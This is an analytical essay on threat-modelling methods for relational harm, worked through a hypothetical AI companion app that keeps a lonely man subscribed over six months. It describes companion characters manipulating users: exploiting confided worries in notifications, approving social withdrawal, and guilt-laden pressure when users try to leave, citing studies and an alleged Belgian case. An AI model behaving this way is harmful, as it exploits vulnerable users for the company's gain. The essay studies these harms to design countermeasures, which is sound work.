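The template's basic path lists the steps by which the misuser normally succeeds. Preconditions must already be true and are within the system's control, while assumptions must also be true but the system cannot guarantee them. The trigger that starts the sequence can be a date or a time of day rather than a person. The worst-case threat is the outcome if the misuse succeeds, and capture points are the places where designers could prevent or detect it.

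The diagram also has arrows between the two kinds of case. Under the rule in Alexander's *Misuse Cases* (2003), a misuse case "threatens" a use case and a use case "mitigates" a misuse case. Stealing a car threatens the owner's use of it, and locking the car mitigates the theft. The thief may then break in and short the ignition, so the designers consider locking the transmission too. Alexander compares the exchange to chess, where a player plans a move by working out the opponent's best reply.

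Sindre and Opdahl originally labelled the countermeasure arrows "prevents" and "detects". According to Røstad's *An extended misuse case notation*, they adopted Alexander's terms in 2005. Røstad prefers "mitigates" because a countermeasure rarely eliminates a threat.

This format helps with slow harm because a path records the order of events. An analyst can write that the man came to rely on the character before it discouraged him from leaving, while a STRIDE table would list these as two unrelated entries. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes a real case with a similar order. A Belgian man who was ill and anxious about the environment talked to a chatbot called Eliza for six weeks before his death. The chatbot allegedly reinforced his despair, and by this account a close emotional bond formed before the manipulation. This is only one case, and the causal claim is an allegation.

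The misuser profile also makes the team write down what the misuser stands to gain. The misuse doesn't have to exploit a technical flaw. Sindre and Opdahl observe that misusers can carry out many threats largely through a system's normal functions. They also point out that a team can record that something should not be possible before anyone knows how to prevent it. A company that makes a companion app could write "the app must not use his father's illness to sell him a subscription" at the first planning meeting and leave the engineering for later.

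### The six months as a misuse case

A team could call the case "Keep a lonely user subscribed" and fill in the template as follows.

| Field | Entry for the companion app |
|---|---|
| Misuser profile | The product team, which wants renewals and may wish him no harm. It needs no special skill or access |
| Preconditions | The memory store keeps what he confides, and both the paid tier and the notifications draw on it |
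| Assumptions | He lives alone, knows few people in the city and is free most evenings |
| Trigger | He tells the character about his father's illness |
| Worst-case threat | He is short of sleep and out of touch with his sister and colleagues, and he goes on paying for the app that contributed to this |
| Others affected | His sister and colleagues; the company, if its methods become public |

The basic path runs from disclosure to attachment, then to pressure to stay and to a further payment. Each countermeasure in the last column interrupts the step beside it.

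| When | Basic path | Capture point |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1. Disclosure: he talks for half an hour before bed, and the app stores what he says about his father | The app asks before it keeps anything about health or family |
| Month 2 | 2. First payment: the free tier no longer recalls older conversations, so he subscribes | Free users keep the memories they have already made |
| Month 3 | 3. Attachment: at ten each evening a notification asks about last night's worry, and he opens the app | The notification service has no access to the memory store |
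| Month 4 | 4. Withdrawal: he skips an evening with colleagues, and the character approves | The company tests replies to such remarks, and the character asks when he will next see them |
| Months 5–6 | 5. Overuse: he talks for two hours a night and stops returning his sister's calls | The usage records flag a steady rise in late-night use, and the app suggests stopping |
| Month 6 | 6. Pressure to stay: he writes that he may cancel, and the character says it would miss him | The app opens a plain cancellation form, and the character does not comment |
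| Month 6 | 7. Further payment: he stays, and the subscription renews | The app shows his monthly hours and asks him to confirm the renewal |

These countermeasures differ in what they can guarantee, and Sindre and Opdahl's template has separate fields for guaranteed prevention and guaranteed detection. Cutting the notification service off from the memory store ensures that no reminder will mention his father. The late-night flag only alerts the company to a possible problem after he is already attached.

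*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) provides experimental evidence for the pressure in step 6. Researchers had GPT pose as a human user of companion apps, exchange four pairs of messages with an app, and then send a farewell. Coders found six kinds of manipulative response in the apps' replies to the farewell, including implying that the user's departure would hurt the character and pressing the user to answer questions. These responses appeared after only four exchanges, so the pressure can start before month six. The team should use the template's field for alternative paths to add one in which the character discourages him from leaving on the first night.

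Another countermeasure at this step is a warning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents a prototype that highlights manipulative language in a chatbot's reply, explains the tactic in a sentence and suggests a hidden incentive that may be behind it. The prototype also keeps a running count of flagged replies. A count suits harm that builds up, but the prototype's summary is a "Session Report", and a companion app would need a summary covering months. The company behind the app would also have to agree to put warnings on its own character's replies.

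On the diagram, this misuse case threatens two ordinary use cases, "Talk before bed" and "Cancel subscription". It also includes several others, such as "Recall a memory" and "Send a reminder", because they are steps toward the harm. His evening with colleagues is harder to place because it isn't a function of the app. Sindre and Opdahl let the analyst set the scope to the whole business and its surroundings. A companion app company would need to choose that scope, or the diagram would leave out most of what he loses.

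The "includes" arrows help a team decide whether to drop a feature, a decision teams often avoid. Sindre and Opdahl argue that the real cost of a feature includes the cost of protecting people from the misuse it makes possible, and that a team should sometimes drop the feature. Personal reminders are a good candidate for dropping because they are easy to build and the user could talk before bed without them.

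Alexander's chess game continues after that. If the company removes the reminders but still judges the product team by return visits, the team may try rewards for daily log-ins, which Rauh and colleagues found in existing apps. Somebody would then have to write the next path. In the car example, the thief and the designers are different people, but here the same company plays both sides and can stop the game by changing the team's target.

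### What the story leaves out

The hardest part of writing this case is thinking of it. Alexander complains similarly that in safety engineering's failure analysis "no work is done on unimagined failures", and he recommends misuse cases as a source of plausible failures to analyze. But the writer of a misuse case has to imagine the failure too. Sindre and Opdahl expected writing the cases to give analysts ideas, and they had begun a library of reusable ones. For relational harm, a library would probably help more than a blank template.

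An LLM might supply some candidates. *ExploreGen* (2024) describes a tool that uses an LLM to generate possible uses of a technology and rate their risks. Twenty-five developers and compliance experts reviewed its output for facial recognition and said many of the uses were unfamiliar, especially ones the literature had overlooked. A similar tool could propose ways of living with a companion app that the app's designers had not considered, but someone would still have to recognize which ones might become harmful after several months.

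The template doesn't formally require a malicious actor, though critics might also object that it does. Under the 2005 definition that Røstad quotes, a misuser may act "either intentionally or inadvertently". Alexander even treats bad weather as an agent "intending" to make a car skid, arguing that people are good at reasoning about hostile intentions. *Misuse Cases for Identifying System Dependability Threats* (Sindre and Opdahl, 2008) also extends the technique beyond security.

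The misuse case template still leads the analyst to look for someone with a goal, because its basic path ends in the misuser's success. The companion case fits well enough, with a renewal as the goal and the harm as a by-product. The product team may be reluctant, though, to name itself as the misuser, a role the standard example gives to a crook. Røstad adds a separate symbol for insiders, including members of the development team, but the example is a disgruntled developer who plants a backdoor.

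The team could avoid the embarrassment by making the character the misuser, much as Alexander does with the weather. But it would then tend to rewrite what the character says in steps 4 and 6 and leave the sales target alone. Whether a relational threat needs an adversary at all is a larger question, but even an inadvertent misuser should be someone who can change the design.

A more serious weakness in practice is that one path cannot show how many users follow it. Many people might complete the first step, sleep better and stop using the AI after a month. The template has room for alternative paths, but it doesn't record how common each one is. Røstad calculates risk as probability multiplied by consequence and treats a misuse case as a starting point for that calculation.

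The choice of countermeasure depends partly on the missing numbers. Removing personal reminders at step 3 would affect every subscriber, including people who find them comforting and are never harmed. A plain cancellation form at step 6 would affect far fewer people, but it would reach this man only after four months of growing dependence. A vivid story can also make a rare outcome seem typical, so a team that had just read this one might restrict the product more than the evidence supports.

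### Harm statements that need no misuser

Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* offers a shorter format. It is part of harms modeling, in which a team considers who could benefit from a product and who could be hurt, including people who never bought it. The guide suggests four sentence templates, and only the one for misuse includes a malicious actor.

| Form | Pattern | A statement for the companion app |
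|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Someone uses a feature for its purpose, and a stakeholder could experience harm | If he uses the character's memory for nightly conversation, he could lose sleep and see less of other people |
| Unintended use | Someone tries to use a feature for another purpose, and a stakeholder could experience harm | If he tried to use the character in place of a doctor, he could put off treatment |
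| System error | A feature fails, and a stakeholder could experience harm | If the memory store failed, he could feel that he had lost a friend |
| Misuse | A malicious actor could use a feature to harm a stakeholder | A dishonest employee could use the memory store to blackmail him |

The intended-use form is important here because it lets a team state in one line that a product can hurt somebody while working as designed, without having to imagine an attacker. Microsoft sensibly includes it because people with good intentions can also violate human rights through a lack of awareness.

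A sentence this short is also easy to dismiss. A manager could reply that almost anything might make someone sleep less, and the team would have no steps, dates or capture points to answer with. The two formats work better together. A team could write a quick intended-use statement for each feature, then expand the most worrying ones into full paths. Starting with the statement lets the team discuss the harm before arguing about who the villain is, and the full path then makes the statement credible.

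### How many threats analysts find

Few experiments compare misuse cases with other methods, and those that do mostly favour attack trees. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* reports an experiment with practitioners at their workplaces. Attack trees tended to help them identify more threats, as in two earlier experiments with students. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) cites this research for the same finding and notes that direct comparisons remain scarce.

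The industrial experiment also showed an advantage for misuse cases, which tended to reveal threats from earlier stages of development. For a companion app, that could matter more than the total number of threats found, because much of the danger comes from early choices about what the character remembers and what the company charges for.

A larger comparison tested Persona non Grata, a method closely related to the misuse case. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes research in which more than 250 students and professionals looked for threats to a drone and an aircraft maintenance application. Some teams used STRIDE, and others used Security Cards, a deck meant to stimulate brainstorming. In Persona non Grata, the team invents an attacker, describes that person's motives and skills, and then writes the misuse cases the attacker might follow.

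Security Cards turned up the most types of threat, but its results varied greatly from team to team, as did those of STRIDE. Persona non Grata turned up fewer types and gave the most consistent results. No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. A company that makes AI companions and relies on misuse cases alone should expect to miss many threats, though different teams might give it similar answers.

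In *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* (Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues, 2019), about 62 students, mostly in pairs, spent roughly half an hour adding misuse cases to a diagram of a web shop. Their 31 diagrams contained 48 distinct kinds of misuse. Three security experts did the same exercise and found 18 kinds, 17 of which the students had also found. The study mainly evaluated bow-tie diagrams, which participants applied to a different problem, so the counts do not show which method finds more.

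The students did well as a group, but their individual diagrams overlapped surprisingly little. Malicious code hidden in the goods appeared in 22 of the 31 diagrams, and no other misuse appeared in more than 13. A company could therefore have several people write cases separately and then pool them, which would take an afternoon.

The students were much weaker at finding ordinary functions that somebody could exploit, and 24 of the 31 diagrams had none. Finding these functions is probably the most important part of the exercise for a companion app. The link between the memory store and the notifications is one such function, and a team that missed it might write a moving story about loneliness without changing the design.

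All these experiments concerned security. Counting threats also favors methods that produce many short entries, since one careful account of a six-month decline would add only one to the total. The results give reason to doubt that analysts will think of everything, but they provide little evidence on whether a story helps a team understand a slow harm once somebody has thought of it.

Time is another practical obstacle. A misuse case builds on a use case, and practitioners often skip writing use cases because it is slow, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Use Case Model Generation from Software Requirements* (Eisenreich, Friedlaender and Wagner, 2025). When five professional engineers in the study used an LLM to help, modelling time fell by 60% and quality stayed about the same. The test was small and covered only ordinary use cases, but it suggests that teams could do this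 groundwork much faster.

### Misuse cases for LLM products

Published examples that apply either template to an LLM product appear to be rare. Some recent work instead has LLMs do the analyst's job. *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges* (2026) gave five models the same description of a security training system and asked each for a list of requirements. The models produced many overlapping entries under different names, which the researchers then had to merge. IBM's MISUSE framework, despite its name, is a different method from misuse cases.

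Others have extended a catalogue of threats instead of writing a path. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) builds on LINDDUN, a privacy counterpart to STRIDE, and adds manipulation, intended or not, as a threat. One of its examples is a sequence in which a workplace chatbot tells an employee that it has approved a holiday and later denies having said so. The framework also covers chatbots that tell people what they want to hear, which comes close to the remark about a quiet night in. However, the catalogue entry does not show in which month the remark begins to matter.

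*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open LLM of the same name, contains the closest published equivalent of a misuse case for a companion. In one of its written misuse scenarios, a chatbot on a dating app or forum imitates a vulnerable person and, in extreme cases, plays a romantic partner to draw someone into an exploitative relationship. The report attributes the danger partly to the model's ability to simulate empathy and sustain long-term interactions. Its scenarios combine a context with risky prompts and an explanation, so they are closer to test scripts than to a path with capture points. In these scenarios, the person behind the chatbot intends to exploit someone, so the report's examples don't cover a company that only wants its customers to renew.

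## The view that the adversary and the thing protected must change

Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of ordinary devices and services to monitor, control or harass someone, often a partner. Researchers who study partner abuse keep meeting abusers who, unlike the crook in the textbook misuse case, never had to steal a password, because they set up the phone themselves or their partner once told them the code. Security teams have mostly failed to plan for this abuse. Researchers who take this view say that is because the teams picture the attacker as an outsider and set out to protect the system. They want teams to plan for an attacker the victim knows, and to protect the victim.

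Coercive control is a relational harm, so a method for finding it in a product should fit the companion app's problem better than STRIDE does.

### An abuser who already has the password

*A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), by Freed, Palmer and colleagues, is one of the fullest accounts of how abusers use technology. It draws on 11 focus groups with 39 survivors in New York and interviews with 50 professionals, including case workers, lawyers and police officers. It sorts 27 kinds of attack into four groups: owning the victim's device or paying for the account, getting into the victim's own accounts by guessing a password or forcing the victim to reveal it, sending harmful messages, and exposing private information such as intimate pictures.

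Very little of this takes technical skill. One survivor's husband bought her a phone and kept the contract in his name, and the phone company refused to let her change the contract. Abusers tracked their partners with services meant for finding lost phones. Participants described three confirmed cases of spyware, and fifteen people suspected it but could not be sure.

Freed and colleagues call this attacker a "UI-bound adversary", someone who logs in correctly and then does harm through the same menus and buttons as everyone else. Analysts use STRIDE to look for a security property that fails, and none fails here. The password is right, the account holder has permission to see the map, and the system works as its designers intended.

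Twenty-eight participants described victims who had shared a password while the relationship was still good, to show that they had nothing to hide. Sharing it did no harm at the time and became dangerous only when the relationship changed. The man in the companion example is in a similar position when he tells the character about his father in the early weeks, long before that information is used in a notification.

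An attorney also described abusers who post threats in a code only the victim understands. A moderator who doesn't know the couple's history will see nothing wrong with such a post. Prosecutors face the same difficulty when they look at one incident of coercive control by itself.

The study documents well what abusers do, but it is weak evidence of how often they do it. All the survivors were women, most had left the relationship, and the researchers recruited them through centres that help victims. A count such as twenty-eight is the number of participants who raised a subject, so it doesn't measure how common the behaviour is among couples.

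Security researchers had largely overlooked attackers who are the victim's partner or relative. In a 2021 talk, *Security Through Care*, Slupska tallied the attackers named in papers on smart-home security. Of 29 mentions, seven were of remote attackers on the network, six of external adversaries, two of burglars or thieves and one of an arsonist. None was explicitly of a partner or relative, though the five mentions of "internal adversaries" could include one.

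The talk also quotes a student analysis of a real smart lock by Fuller, Jenkins and Tjølsen at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They found that a co-owner could put his phone in airplane mode before the other owner revoked his access, and still be able to open the door. They thought this "unlikely to be a problem in practice" because owners should only share ownership with people they "trust immensely", but that advice would exclude very few spouses.

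In *Safer (Cyber)Spaces*, Słupska (2022) thinks such gaps reflect who draws up the threat models. Security researchers have extensively studied the "evil maid" attack, in which a hotel maid tampers with a travelling businessman's laptop while he is out. They have studied threats to the maid much less, although hotel workers suffer high rates of harassment. An abusive partner is also far more likely than a maid to have repeated access to someone's device. The same applies to companion apps. If nobody on the product team lives alone and talks to the character every night, the team may find it hard to imagine how that affects a person.

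An abuser is not easy to stop even when designers know about him. Hutchings argues in *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox* that a parent who tracks a child's journey to school and a man who tracks his partner are doing technically the same thing. Software cannot distinguish care from control, and a company can't remove the man's use without breaking the parent's. Hutchings therefore recommends that designers treat abuse as something any user might do in the wrong circumstances, and make secret monitoring difficult by default.

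### The four questions applied to a smart lock

Slupska and Tanczer (2021), in *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence*, kept Shostack's four questions and changed the attacker. They began with five common threats from earlier studies of abuse:

| Threat | What the abuser does |
|---|---|
| Ownership-based access | Uses the rights of an account holder to track someone or shut them out |
| Account or device compromise | Guesses a password or coerces the victim into giving it up |
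| Harmful messages | Contacts the victim, or the victim's friends, family or employer, without consent |
| Exposure of information | Publishes private material or threatens to |
| Gaslighting | Makes the victim doubt their own sanity, for instance by changing the heating remotely |

They then made up a smart lock to use as a worked example. The lock is a knob on the inside of a front door, and a phone can turn it over Bluetooth. The app records who opened the door and when. An "Owner" can read that record and add or remove people, while a "Guest" can only lock and unlock the door.

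Slupska and Tanczer answer "What can go wrong?" with five simple ways for an abuser to get control of the lock and eight kinds of abuse that follow. He may already be the Owner, pick up the victim's phone, obtain the password, damage the lock, or use the home Wi-Fi if the device trusts everyone on it. He can then, for example, read from the record exactly when she leaves and returns, or unlock the door just before she gets home so that she thinks she forgot to lock it. He can even use a security feature to harm her, by trying the door with a phone that has no access so that the lock sends her an alert and she knows he was there.

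Their third answer contains 19 countermeasures. Several redistribute power between the people in the house, and few resemble a stronger password, because the abuser can often get past one. The company could remove the distinction between Owner and Guest, or require everyone to approve changes to important settings. It could notify all users whenever somebody reads the access record, which would expose a person who checks it obsessively. It could also make the record impossible to edit, so a victim could later prove her former partner broke a protection order.

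Slupska and Tanczer acknowledge that an abuser could use many of these measures for his own ends. Removing his access may also provoke him to violence. If two people accuse each other of abuse, the lock company has neither the experience nor the authority to decide between them. Slupska and Tanczer therefore look for designs that make abuse harder in general, without expecting to eliminate it.

Whom a feature helps can also change with time. The lock's access record helps an abuser monitor his partner while they live together, and it may help her in court after she leaves. Slupska and Tanczer cite earlier research by Matthews and colleagues that divides survivors' experience with technology into physical control, escape and life apart. Their own list of threats doesn't include these phases, but they would be easy to add. A team building an AI companion could likewise ask each question separately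 about the first week, the period of heaviest use and the attempt to leave.

The fourth question, "Did we do a good job?", gets the least satisfying answer, because the lock is hypothetical and no manufacturer tested the countermeasures. Slupska and Tanczer suggest checking a model like theirs against survivors' reports, and they would like future models to use statistics on how often each kind of abuse happens. They also expect companies to redesign products after release as new abuses come to light.

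### Two lists of what abusers do

A full analysis of this kind takes knowledge that most product teams lack, and two groups have tried to condense it into a list of prompts. Nuttall, in *Mitigating malicious intent with MISUSE threat modelling*, describes the list that a team at IBM created. Nuttall criticizes older methods because they focus on threats to a company's assets. MISUSE focuses on the person who might get hurt, and its six letters stand for an abuser's possible goals: to manipulate someone, isolate them from people who could help, spy on them, undermine their self-esteem or reputation, scare them, or embarrass them.

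The six headings in Nuttall's article describe what one person wants to do to another, whereas STRIDE's describe what happens to a system. A product manager with no security training could probably use Nuttall's headings immediately, but the article contains no worked example to show that they are useful.

*Threat Me Right*, by Turk and colleagues at Cambridge, went further and tested its list, HARMS, on a product. The name stands for harassment, access and infiltration, restrictions, manipulation and tampering, and surveillance. Each heading has a few questions for a team to ask. Under restrictions, for example, the team asks whether one user can limit what another can do, and under manipulation, whether somebody could obtain information through the system and use it for coercive control.

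Real attacks often fall into several categories at once. Turk and colleagues give the example of someone who watches a person type a door code, uses it to get in, hides a camera, and blackmails the victim with the recordings. They warn that a team must look for such combinations and not stop after filling in each category. This is good advice, but the list of categories does not record which step came first or how long the sequence took.

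In *Prevention of Interpersonal HARMS Through Threat Modelling*, Turk and Talas (2026) recommend running HARMS at the same time as STRIDE or the privacy method LINDDUN, and in exactly the same way. They expect this to take companies little extra effort. They argue for doing it early by citing the history of AirTags and similar trackers, which companies sold for finding lost keys and stalkers soon began using. The makers added protections after heavy press coverage, then had to improve them because the first versions worked badly.

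### HARMS and STRIDE on one smart speaker

Turk and colleagues compared the two lists by applying both to a smart speaker with a voice assistant, such as an Amazon Echo. They also matched the headings that overlap, and the table follows their matching.

| HARMS heading | What HARMS found | STRIDE counterpart | What STRIDE found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | The speaker reads out abusive messages, plays loud music or sounds alarms at night; linked lights flicker | None | Nothing comparable |
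| Access and infiltration | Anyone within earshot can send messages, shop or change the schedule through the owner's account | Spoofing; elevation of privilege | Anyone who speaks can pass as the owner; a laser can imitate voice commands from outside; fake updates can install malicious software |
| Restrictions | Whoever sets up the speaker gives another adult a child's account | Denial of service | An attacker trains the speaker to his own voice, removes the owner's account or breaks the hardware |
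| Manipulation and tampering | Someone deletes appointments and alarms, so the victim feels disorganised and doubts their memory | Tampering | Someone disconnects the mute button or hides a camera inside |
| Surveillance | A "drop-in" call lets someone listen to the room; old queries and reminders reveal routines | Information disclosure | Microphones pick up conversations; an attacker reads the stored history |
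| None | Nothing under a separate heading | Repudiation | Someone edits the logs to hide an action or blame another user |

Harassment is the only HARMS heading without a STRIDE counterpart. The other four overlap with STRIDE, but the two analyses often describe different attackers. Under tampering, the STRIDE attacker has a screwdriver and the technical skill to use it, while the HARMS attacker deletes a dentist's appointment. Survivors' accounts to Freed and colleagues suggest that the second is much closer to what usually happens. The emphasis differs even where the lists agree most closely. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Human HARMS*, a blog post about the method, surveillance means watching a person, while information disclosure is about stored data and leaks.

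STRIDE also found things that HARMS missed, including the laser and the altered hardware. Turk and colleagues conclude that teams should use more than one method, and their results support that.

Their claim about how much STRIDE leaves out is weaker. They say it covers only two of Slupska and Tanczer's five threats, account compromise (under elevation of privilege) and exposure of information. They also say that gaslighting does not fit well into any earlier framework. Yet their own STRIDE analysis of the speaker includes, under repudiation, an attacker who hides his actions from other users to gaslight them. Ownership-based access is also debatable, because an owner who shuts someone out could count as denial of service. Of the five threats, only harmful messages clearly fall outside STRIDE.

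The score therefore depends on how strictly a team reads the STRIDE letters. A team that reads them strictly finds no threat when an owner removes a guest, because the owner has permission and no security property fails. A team that treats the letters as prompts, as Shostack recommends, could reach four of the five, but it would probably need someone who already knew how abusers behave. Turk and colleagues did know, which may be why their STRIDE analysis included gaslighting. An ordinary security team using the same six categories might have written only about forged logs.

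The main weakness of the comparison is that the people who invented HARMS carried out both analyses, on one device, and no independent team repeated the exercise. They had drawn up the list from research on abuse in the home that already covers smart speakers, so the test could not show whether HARMS helps a team discover a harm that nobody has described. A better experiment would have separate groups of engineers each apply one of the two lists to an unfamiliar product. Turk and Talas report no such trial in their later paper.

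Turk and colleagues acknowledge two other gaps. Researchers have written few good descriptions of the people who commit interpersonal abuse, including their motives and resources. Unlike STRIDE's headings, most HARMS headings do not suggest a remedy, because a harm such as harassment has no matching security property to restore.

### Asking the people at risk

A list of threats can only contain what its makers already know. Human-centered threat modeling tries to avoid this limit by asking people what threatens them and what they do about it. In *SoK*, Usman and Zappala searched about 9,200 papers from six conferences between 2018 and 2023 and analysed 78 that used this approach. Most relied on interviews. Only 22 described their work as threat modeling, and 13 of those included an adversary in the model.

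From these papers, Usman and Zappala built a four-part framework. Researchers learn about a person's context, such as their culture, circumstances and experience with technology. They ask what the person fears or has suffered, and what they do to protect themselves. Finally, they ask how well that works and what ought to change. Researchers treat the people at risk as the experts and learn from them, whereas in software security the engineers are the experts on the system.

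Usman and Zappala excluded threat models that researchers had designed without talking directly to the people concerned. That standard would also exclude the smart-lock analysis and HARMS, because both came from earlier studies. It may be too strict for a company with a release date, but a team that fills in five headings in a meeting room can easily believe, mistakenly, that it has understood the users.

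Published papers seldom describe the work that goes into these interviews. For *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025), Usman, Zou and Zappala spoke to 23 researchers about that work. Many said they spent a long time with a community before collecting any data, by attending events, running workshops or turning up. They also learned to avoid the obvious questions. One researcher talked with participants for half an hour about things they did to protect their privacy, then asked what privacy meant to them and got almost no answer. Asking about uncomfortable situations, or about what people disliked in a product, worked better.

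A companion company could use this advice before it had any customers, by talking to people who use other companion apps. It might learn more by asking what they did last Friday evening, or what happened when they last tried to stop, than by asking whether they had become dependent, which would reveal little.

Interviews are seriously limited as a way to study slow harm, though, because they mainly reveal the threats that people notice. The researchers told Usman and colleagues about people who used smart televisions without realising they were online. Prompting these people risked putting the worry into their heads. The man in the example would be even harder to interview, because in the third month he would probably say that the app helped him sleep and that he was glad it asked about his father. The survivors in New York could describe a pattern because most of them had left it. A companion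 team would therefore need to interview former users, and perhaps their relatives, as well as satisfied customers.

Following people over time would help, but some researchers avoid longer studies because participants drop out. The results are also hard to turn into something engineers can use. One researcher and a cryptographer tried to draw a diagram placing people's reported threats on their devices and data flows, but they eventually gave up because they could not find a form that seemed both accurate and meaningful. A product team may therefore have to keep the interviews alongside its data-flow diagram and consult both.

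### MISUSE and HARMS on the companion app

The fairest first test is to use the two lists as their makers intended. Suppose the man has a former girlfriend in the city he left, who knows his password because he gave it to her when they lived together. A team using HARMS would quickly identify her as a possible adversary. She can log in and read what he has told the character about his father, his work and perhaps her (surveillance). She can rewrite the character's description so that it repeats her opinion of him (manipulation). If the subscription is in her name, she can cancel it and leave him with a character that remembers only the past week (restrictions).

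These risks are real, and the smart-lock analysis suggests ways to address them. The app could alert him to a new log-in, show when somebody last opened his memories, and let someone pay for the account without being able to read it. Notifications could leave out what he is worried about, since anyone near the phone might see them. A team using STRIDE could arrive at the same measures by considering spoofing and information disclosure, but it would be more likely to start with a stranger as the adversary.

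None of this happened to him in the original story, which has no former girlfriend and no break-in. The table applies MISUSE to those six months as they stand.

| Abuser's aim | Closest match in the six months | Why it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate | A notification uses last night's worry to bring him back; the character says it would miss him | The team wants a renewal and has no wish to control him |
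| Isolate | The character approves when he skips an evening with colleagues, and he stops returning his sister's calls | Nobody blocks or censors his contact with anyone |
| Spy | The app stores what he confides and when he is usually awake | He supplied this willingly and pays for the app to remember it |
| Undermine | He is tired at work, and constant comfort may leave him less sure that he can cope alone | The character never insults him, and he often feels better afterwards |
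| Scare | He may fear losing the character's memories of his father if he stops paying | Nobody threatens him |
| Embarrass | He may be too ashamed of the hours he spends to tell his sister | Nobody is trying to shame him |

Isolation transfers best. It brings his sister and colleagues into the analysis without the word changing meaning, whereas a STRIDE team had to treat his free evenings as a service that the app had taken down. To look for isolation before release, the team could also check how the character responds when a user mentions plans with friends, and whether notifications arrive at an hour when people might otherwise be out.

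The category of undermining is useful if it includes milder behavior. An abuser may wear someone down by telling them they are useless, and a team can easily test for a character that does this. Kindness that leaves a person less confident without the app is harder to detect. MISUSE at least includes self-esteem, which none of the security lists did, and a team could test whether the character encourages a user to handle a problem himself or only offers to talk about it again tomorrow.

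Pressure has no letter of its own in either list, but it fits under manipulation in both. Research on abuse suggests looking for it at the end of the relationship, when, according to Hutchings, a survivor is often in most danger. The comparison is limited, because deleting an app does not put the user at risk of attack. Still, a companion team with only an afternoon for this work would do well to examine cancellation and account deletion, where the character tells the user it would miss him.

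HARMS gives more uneven results, partly because of its wording. About half of its questions name a user as the wrongdoer, such as whether users can gaslight others or whether one user can restrict another. This app has only one user, so the team would answer no and be falsely reassured. The questions that leave the wrongdoer unnamed work better. One asks whether anyone could obtain information through the system for use in coercive control. It leads the team to the link between the memory store and the notification service, even though "coercive" is too strong a word for what happens to the user.

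Both lists assume a human abuser who uses the product against somebody else. Nuttall describes the six headings as a perpetrator's possible malevolent intents, and Turk and colleagues write about malicious users who share a system with their victims. A product team could go through either list, correctly note that nobody wants to harm the man, and leave most of the cells empty. It could put the company or the character in the abuser's place, but whether that makes sense is a separate question.

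The remedies depend on this assumption even more than the prompts do. Many of the smart-lock measures warn the victim about another person or reduce that person's power. The man would learn nothing from a log-in alert, because he is the one logging in. The company could use the lock's access trail to track its own access and tell him each time the notification service reads his memories, but he might just be pleased that the character was thinking of him.

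Freed and colleagues propose that designers make a product harder for abusers to use while keeping it easy for everyone else. Designers can't do this when an app has only one user, because every restriction falls on the person it is supposed to protect. If the company ends sessions at eleven at night, it may stop the two-hour conversations the user has in the sixth month, but it may also take away the half hour that helped him sleep in the first month.

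In research on abuse, Slupska and Tanczer object to safety guides that expect victims to check the settings on every device they own, because victims are already under great strain. An AI companion company could likewise leave users to manage on their own by adding a timer to the settings menu and doing nothing else. Users who are lonely and short of sleep are not in a good position to enforce their own limits late at night.

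Hutchings's observation that software cannot distinguish care from control carries over most completely. The same message at ten in the evening, asking a user how his father is, could come from a worried friend, from a partner who wants to keep him at home, or from a service that gets more return visits by sending it. An investigator can try to find out what a human sender wanted. If the app sent the message, the team would learn more by finding out whether the user still sees his colleagues and calls his sister as often as he did before he installed it.

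## The view that analysis should start from the relationship

Some researchers think a team should start with the ways relationships go wrong, then work back to the parts of a product that might contribute. The team would first ask questions such as whether the man still calls his sister. An engineer could study every component of the app without learning the answer.

One argument for starting from the relationship is that lists of harms written for other kinds of AI leave out much of what happens in a relationship. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) first tried to classify harmful conversations with Replika using categories from existing lists of AI harms, such as loss of agency and financial loss. Two researchers tried these on 400 conversations and kept finding behaviour that did not fit, including manipulation, sexual harassment and infidelity. The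 team then rebuilt its categories using research on human relationships. One user felt deeply hurt after a Replika described having sex with others, and a security engineer would be unlikely to list infidelity among the harms a chatbot could cause.

### From a trait to its causes and harms

Knox and colleagues offer the most detailed method of this kind. They collect possible harmful traits of AI companions from real incidents, expert discussions and science fiction, which they include because risks can appear in it long before researchers discuss them. The group, which includes computer scientists, a psychologist and specialists in law, communication and English, keeps the traits its members find plausibly harmful. For four traits, they give a short narrative and examples, suggest what causes the trait and what harm it might do, and compare it with a better design. They discuss fourteen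 others more briefly.

The causes come from a shared list of eight, including commercial incentives, short design cycles and training data that contains the trait. Another cause on the list is designing for "first-order agency", which means giving people what they want now even if they would rather not want it. The paper's example is handing a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit. The harms come from a shared list of eleven, ranging from reduced autonomy and weaker human relationships to death.

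Using the same lists for every trait lets a team see which causes recur. Knox and colleagues list commercial incentives and short design cycles as causes of three of the traits they analyse in detail: the missing endpoint, the risk that a company discontinues the companion, and a clingy manner that discourages users from seeing other people. A company that tested its product for longer before release might therefore reduce several problems at once.

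Knox and colleagues map the result with arrows from causes to traits and from traits to harms. They say that the arrows are largely speculative and that each is a hypothesis for researchers to test, for instance in a randomised trial. A diagram can make a guess look like a finding, so a team that borrows one of these maps should state on it that the arrows are largely speculative.

### A relationship with no natural endpoint

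The narrative for the missing endpoint is a Reddit post by a Replika user who had come to care about the character and then realised that its existence seemed to depend on their visits. The user worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk, and felt negligent for having created it. Knox and colleagues suggest that such guilt can keep people in a relationship they might otherwise end.

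The table applies their analysis to the man and his companion app. They don't specify how to design the tests, so the last column lists some possible tests.

| Link in the map | What it would mean for the man | How a company might test it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial incentives lead to a missing endpoint | Renewals pay for the app, and nothing in it ever suggests that he might be finished with it | Compare subscription companions with ones sold for a single payment |
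| Short design cycles lead to a missing endpoint | The team has watched people use the app for a week, but never for six months | Follow a small group of users for six months before a wide release, and see what the designers change |
| Designing for first-order agency leads to a missing endpoint | He wants to keep talking at midnight, and he also wants to be rested at work | Ask users the next morning whether they are glad they stayed up |
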